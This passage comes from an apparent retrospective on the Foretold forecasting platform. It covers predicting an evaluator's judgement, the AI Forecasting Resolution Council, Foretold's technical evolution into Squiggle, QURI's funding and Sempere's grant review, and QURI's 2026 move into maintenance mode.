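The claims forecasters can handle may also be the least important. The companion article describes a hypothetical venture capitalist who asks a crowd to predict each investment decision. The crowd always answers no and is right 99 times out of 100, but the hundredth company would have earned more than all the others combined. A similar problem had already come up with the two Roman books. Both did very well when Van Nostrand checked their individual claims, but one explained the fall of Rome by climate and disease and the other by military defeat. As she noted in *Epistemic Spot Checks*, they can't both be correct. Accurate forecasts of every small claim would not have settled why Rome fell.

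Readers on LessWrong were nonetheless impressed when the site reviewed its posts from 2019. One called the experiment the most serious attempt they knew of to amplify someone's reasoning in this way, but "only a baby step". Another liked the method but did not find the results very surprising. These assessments seem about right, since the experiment made it plausible that motivated forecasters can anticipate a careful researcher's conclusions but did not show how much the method costs or how widely it applies.

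### Questions without a fixed answer

Predicting an evaluator's judgement appeals to people interested in AI because it allows vaguer questions. A tournament normally needs questions that a rule can settle beyond dispute, such as what the best score on a particular test will be by a particular date. People often want to ask something closer to "How near will we be to artificial general intelligence by then?", meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. No fixed rule settles that, but forecasters can try to predict the judgement a trusted person will give when the date arrives.

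Lagerros and Goldhaber applied the idea in the AI Forecasting Resolution Council, a panel of researchers with technical knowledge of AI who would settle such questions for any forecasting project. Terraform and Goldhaber, in *AI Forecasting Infrastructure*, present it alongside a dictionary of AI terms and a database of 76 questions about AI progress. (Terraform is evidently Lagerros's forum name.)

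The council's announcement used the board game Othello as an example. Someone in 2000 might have predicted that by 2020 a program would play Othello at a superhuman level after learning only from games against itself. The techniques arrived in time, but if nobody bothered to build that program, a good forecast would count as wrong under a strict rule. The council could instead judge whether someone could have built it with 2020 technology. It could also compare programs tested on different versions of a game, or decide what counts as knowledge programmers put in by hand.

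Parallel's sign-up form asked members for about three hours per batch of questions, plus two to six hours of overhead, in return for a symbolic payment. Batches might come about once a quarter. Members would publicly pledge to vote on a set date but would not have to explain their votes. Not requiring explanations reduces the work for busy researchers, but it also makes their judgement harder to predict, because forecasters learn less about how the panel thinks. With Van Nostrand, forecasters could study years of published reasoning. It is unclear whether forecasting projects made much use of the council.

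The word "amplification" also comes from AI research. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had proposed iterated amplification as a way to train AI on tasks too hard for a person to judge alone. A person answers difficult questions with the help of several copies of an AI model, a new model learns to imitate the combined result, and the process repeats. The Foretold team borrowed the idea of predicting what a trusted judge would say and checking a random sample. Its experiment used no AI model and did not repeat the process, and the team described its aim as practical and short-term. One commenter was mildly concerned about giving the term a second meaning.

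### The work of forecasting and of writing questions

Even people who wanted to use Foretold this way found it difficult. Participants had to understand the scoring rule, the input format, the random choice of claims and the idea of giving a distribution as an answer. Van Nostrand did not learn to combine several curves into one until the third round, and found that this was good for hedging but made the answers hard to understand. The site could not export its graphs, so she took screenshots. Her blogging software did not accept them, and she had to move her claims and conclusions to a separate document.

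It is difficult to express a view about history as a probability curve, whatever the software. The team considered giving Van Nostrand a "distribution buddy", who would interview her and work out which curve matched her beliefs while she focused on the research. Forecasters could divide the work in a similar way, with some finding evidence and others converting it into numbers. Either arrangement would add paid hours to a method that already cost more than the researcher it was meant to imitate.

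Someone also has to write the questions. A small team forecasting its own questions can rely on shared context, but strangers need every term spelled out, as the trial on *The Fate of Rome* showed. AI agents have since taken over much of this work for yes-or-no questions with precise rules. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that generated 1,499 such questions. It estimates that about 96% were verifiable and unambiguous, a better rate than on Metaculus, and that the system resolved about 95% correctly. Predicting an evaluator's judgment, however, was meant for questions that such rules don't cover.

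## How Foretold passed into QURI and was wound down

By the time Gooen opened Foretold's beta in October 2019, he had spent about $25,000 of the LTFF's $90,000. If he used up the first grant of $20,000 before drawing on the second, from April 2019, he spent only about $5,000 of the second grant on the site before it opened, leaving most of that grant for later work.

Neither Gooen nor the fund seems to have published an account of the other $65,000. The LTFF was one of two funders of the experiment with Van Nostrand, so some of the money may have gone there. But the LTFF's funding for that experiment could also have come from its separate grant to Jacob L., who was evidently Lagerros.

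The $25,000 is also less than the full cost of building the site, because it excludes Gooen's own time. He had spent much of the previous year on coding and development while at the Future of Humanity Institute, where he also researched forecasting.

### A nonprofit for several projects

Gooen wrote at the launch that he intended a nonprofit to support Foretold. That nonprofit was the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI). According to an early history page by QURI, its founders set it up in 2019 for future projects by both Gooen and Parallel Forecast. Goldhaber and Lagerros joined the board and had a separate budget for Parallel's ventures, though the page describes that budget as inactive. Because QURI was set up for other projects too, it could drop Foretold without closing.

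In 2020 QURI obtained tax-exempt status, and Gooen left the Future of Humanity Institute to work on it full-time. Nuño Sempere, who later reviewed the LTFF's grants, joined the same year. QURI also helped a group called Epidemic Forecasting with operations, funding and forecasts based on human judgement. The LTFF had made its grant to Gooen personally, and it is not clear whether the unspent part passed to QURI.

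### When work on Foretold stopped

Gooen does not appear to have said publicly when he stopped developing Foretold, or why. The best evidence on timing comes from dated traces of the work, such as his public notebooks on Observable, a website for writing and running code. Fifteen notebooks date from September to December 2019, many of them about scoring or entering forecasts. Five more date from March and April 2020. Four of these generated tables of Foretold questions, and one of the four was for Ought. The next notebook is from January 2023 and is about Squiggle, the language that grew out of Foretold's editor.

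The notebooks are only a rough guide, because the site's main code was elsewhere and Lagerros was still writing a tutorial on Foretold's scoring in August 2020. That November, Gooen wrote in QURI's *Squiggle Overview (2020)* that he hoped people would one day use the new language to submit complex predictions on Foretold and other platforms. So he had not given up on the site, though he had decided to put his effort into the language.

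Foretold still had active questions in 2021, when QURI's search tool Metaforecast collected some of them. A later version of QURI's About page, from 2023 or after, lists Squiggle as the main active project and Guesstimate and Metaforecast as others that QURI runs, but doesn't mention Foretold. In *QURI is moving into maintenance mode*, Gooen (2026) wrote that Foretold and Metaforecast "haven't been functioning for some time". Active development probably ended in 2020, and the site stopped working sometime between 2021 and 2026.

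The reason is harder to establish. Foretold had few visible users, and the pandemic gave QURI other work in 2020, either of which could have contributed. The editor had also become an interesting project in its own right, and it could be useful without a community of forecasters.

### From the editor to Squiggle

Squiggle is the only later project documented as technically descended from Foretold. In *Squiggle* (2020), QURI's technical account of the language, Gooen estimated that 90% of the work on it had gone into the distribution editor over several years, starting with Guesstimate. Only the remaining 10%, on custom functions, was recent.

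Gooen had hoped to use Guesstimate's editor in Foretold unchanged. Guesstimate draws random samples and displays them as a histogram, which is good enough for a spreadsheet, but Foretold's log score needed a smooth curve. Gooen tried kernel density estimation, which replaces each sample with a small bump and adds the bumps together, but could not get it to work well. The curves looked strange to users, and the random sampling made the scores depend partly on luck.

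He found this worst for distributions with long tails. Suppose a forecaster types "5 to 20" for the millions of dollars a charity will raise, and the charity raises $50 million. If the software draws 10,000 samples from the resulting lognormal curve, there is about an even chance that none will be above 50. The smoothed curve may then have almost no density at the answer, and the forecaster gets a terrible score. Another set of samples from the same forecast could include two or three near 50 and score much better.

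The team therefore built an editor that calculated simple combinations directly, without sampling. For instance, it could mix two curves by adding their heights at each point. It could not multiply two uncertain quantities, so the site used the old editor for calculations like that, and users had to keep track of two slightly different ways of typing a forecast.

Combining the two methods properly required an interpreter, a program that reads what the user types and works out how to calculate each part. Sebastian Kosch wrote the first version and Gooen extended it. By then it was easy to add variables and functions, and the editor was most of the way to being a small programming language. Gooen took the editor out of another application, WideDomain, and renamed it Squiggle.

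On Foretold, forecasting a share price for each of the next ten years took ten questions and ten distributions. In Squiggle, a forecaster could write one function instead. Gooen's example was a single line that multiplied Tesla's current share price by "0.97 to 1.08" once for each year ahead. For a share that costs $100 today, this gives a range of about $74 to $216 after ten years, and the same line covers every date in between. Functions are a possible answer to the problem Gooen had described in his grant application, of making thousands of related questions manageable, although he does not present them that way.

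Squiggle could also have simplified automated forecasting. A program that submitted a forecast to Foretold had to calculate the curve itself and send it as a long list of points. Gooen wanted the program to send a short piece of Squiggle code instead, from which the platform would calculate the curve. Foretold does not seem to have gained this feature.

QURI released Squiggle in early access in 2022. Its main engineer from that year was Slava Matyuhin, evidently the Vyacheslav Matyuhin to whom the LTFF had given $50,000 for a community centre in Moscow. The fund made that grant in one of the two rounds in which it also funded Gooen.

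### Metaforecast, Guesstimate and RoastMyPost

There is less evidence that QURI's other projects drew on Foretold. Metaforecast, which Sempere led with Gooen's support, was a free website for searching forecasts from more than ten platforms, updated daily. At its launch in 2021 it covered about 2,100 active questions, about 1,200 of them from Metaculus. The first version took a few weeks to build, and QURI attributed this speed partly to technologies and skills it had already developed. Some of these may have come from Foretold.

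Metaforecast used Foretold as one of its data sources. It rated each question's reliability from one to five stars, based on the judgement of people who knew the platforms. Foretold's questions got two stars, while dashboards from Good Judgment's superforecasters got four. Metaforecast's makers also complained that question names followed no system, the problem Gooen had hoped to address with Ken. Metaforecast did not solve it and offered only a simple text search.

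Metaforecast avoided part of the problem Habryka worried about, finding users, because it did not need its own forecasters. Other organisations recruited forecasters and wrote and resolved the questions.

Gooen founded Guesstimate as a startup in 2016, and QURI absorbed it in 2023, so Guesstimate's inclusion in QURI is not evidence of what the grant produced.

On 17 December 2025, Gooen announced RoastMyPost, which uses large language models to evaluate blog posts and other writing. Two days later he posted a proposal for reducing the variation in language models' judgements by sampling many of them. Both are reminiscent of the experiment with Van Nostrand, but there is no sign that RoastMyPost reused any of Foretold's code, and many people around Gooen were interested in checking written claims long before he built either tool.

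### QURI's later funding

The largest known funder of QURI was the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises grant recommendations for a few wealthy donors, chiefly the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Its own list shows $200,000 for QURI in the first half of 2020, in three parts, $461,000 in the first half of 2022, and $62,000 in 2024. The EA Forum's page on QURI lists a further $200,000 from the Future Fund, a charity backed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. By June 2022, the two funders had committed about $861,000, more than nine times what the LTFF had given Gooen for Foretold.

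The grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund were all for general support, with no project attached, so they can't simply be counted as a return on the 2019 grant. The first $200,000 is the most likely to be connected to it, because it came within a year or so of the beta, when Foretold was QURI's most visible piece of software. Even then, the donors may have been backing Gooen for Guesstimate or for his research. By 2022 QURI had other staff and other products, and Squiggle was taking up more of its time. Nobody has published the assessors' reasons in enough detail to show whether they would have given less if Foretold had never existed.

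Andrew Critch, who established the Survival and Flourishing Fund with Tallinn's support, has also served on QURI's board. This does not mean that he influenced the grants, since a changing group of independent assessors recommends them and the dates of his board service are not public. But the connection is a reason not to treat the later funding as an outsider's judgment of Foretold.

### Sempere's review

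The closest thing to an evaluation of the grant is Sempere's 2021 review of the LTFF's November 2018 and April 2019 rounds. He rated 23 grants worth $803,650 in total. He judged that six had done better than expected, five had done as well as expected, three had fallen short of what he hoped, and three had failed. He found very little information about the other six, which had received more than a third of the money.

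Sempere left out five more grants, worth $195,000, because of a perceived conflict of interest. The public text does not identify them, but they very probably included Gooen's two grants, since Sempere worked at QURI and Gooen had suggested the review. Gooen's grants totalled $90,000, which would fit within the $195,000. Sempere also did not rate grants where people had given him personal information without expecting him to evaluate them later. His grant-by-grant assessments are in a private version that he shared with some of the fund's members. He published only two as examples, covering Matyuhin's Moscow centre and Robert Miles's AI safety videos.

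Sempere kept the rest private because his ratings were speculative and he thought a bad public rating could hurt people who had taken a reasonable risk. He had relied mainly on brief web searches, aiming to get most of the value of a full evaluation in a fraction of the time. These are fair reasons, and leaving out his employer's project was better than rating it. But as a result, the one systematic review of these rounds contains nothing about Foretold that an outsider can use.

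Gooen served as a guest manager at the LTFF in 2021. Few people understood this kind of project well enough to judge it, and many of those who did had also built or funded it.

### Maintenance mode

On 19 June 2026, Gooen announced that QURI would stop developing new software and doing new research. He was leaving to work on AI safety at Google DeepMind, starting the following week. QURI had always been small, and for the previous year it had been mainly him. He would remain president of the board, and QURI would have a couple of part-time contractors but no full-time staff.

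Guesstimate, RoastMyPost and Squiggle Hub, the website where people write and share Squiggle models, would keep running. QURI would pay for hosting, install security updates and review outside contributions when it could. It had enough money committed to do this for at least four years. Gooen wrote that "impactful researchers" still used Guesstimate and Squiggle, and that both were cheap to maintain.

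QURI planned to formally end Foretold and Metaforecast, but the announcement gives no completion date. The decision changed little for users because neither site had been working. Gooen invited anyone interested in reviving one of the projects to contact him.

He said he left mainly because he had felt constrained by compute budgets, which probably means what a small nonprofit could afford to spend on running AI models, and because he had become more concerned about short AI timelines. After much deliberation, he decided that the job at DeepMind had a higher expected value for him than continuing QURI.

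In the 2024 argument over forecasting grants, Gooen objected to comparing a young field with AI safety. Two years later he had to make a similar comparison for his own career, and he chose AI safety. This does not mean he had come to agree with the critics, since he was choosing between one job and what had become nearly a one-person organisation, and he wrote that he remained excited about the projects he was leaving.

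Dawn Drescher, who was interested in taking over QURI, estimated in the comments that her plans would need about $1 million over two years. Gooen was unsure how easily she could raise it. QURI had mostly asked for much less, a year at a time, and had still found fundraising "definitely not trivial". Most effective altruist funders now concentrated on areas such as technical AI safety and biological risks. The Future Fund had been interested in QURI's kind of work for a while, and Coefficient Giving later had a forecasting fund, but both closed fairly quickly. Coefficient Giving's fund was evidently the programme whose launch had set off the 2024 argument. Gooen thought money from Anthropic, the AI company, might change the situation, but he had not seen this happen yet.

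Drescher also asked why Guesstimate and Squiggle had not become businesses. Gooen answered that the market was small and that finding a larger one would probably have meant changing the product. He doubted that Squiggle offered large companies enough, especially as language models were changing what people needed from decision tools. He had mainly wanted to help researchers in and around effective altruism, which he found more motivating than selling to companies.

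He was not sure there was much point in taking over QURI. It had a simple brand and a niche community that knew its history, but no staff and little intellectual property. Someone who wanted to do related research might do as well to start a new organisation. On 22 June, Gooen released a collection of his unpublished drafts and notes for people who wanted the ideas. He had organised and summarised them with the help of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Most are fairly old, and the earliest date from 2017, before he began work on Foretold.
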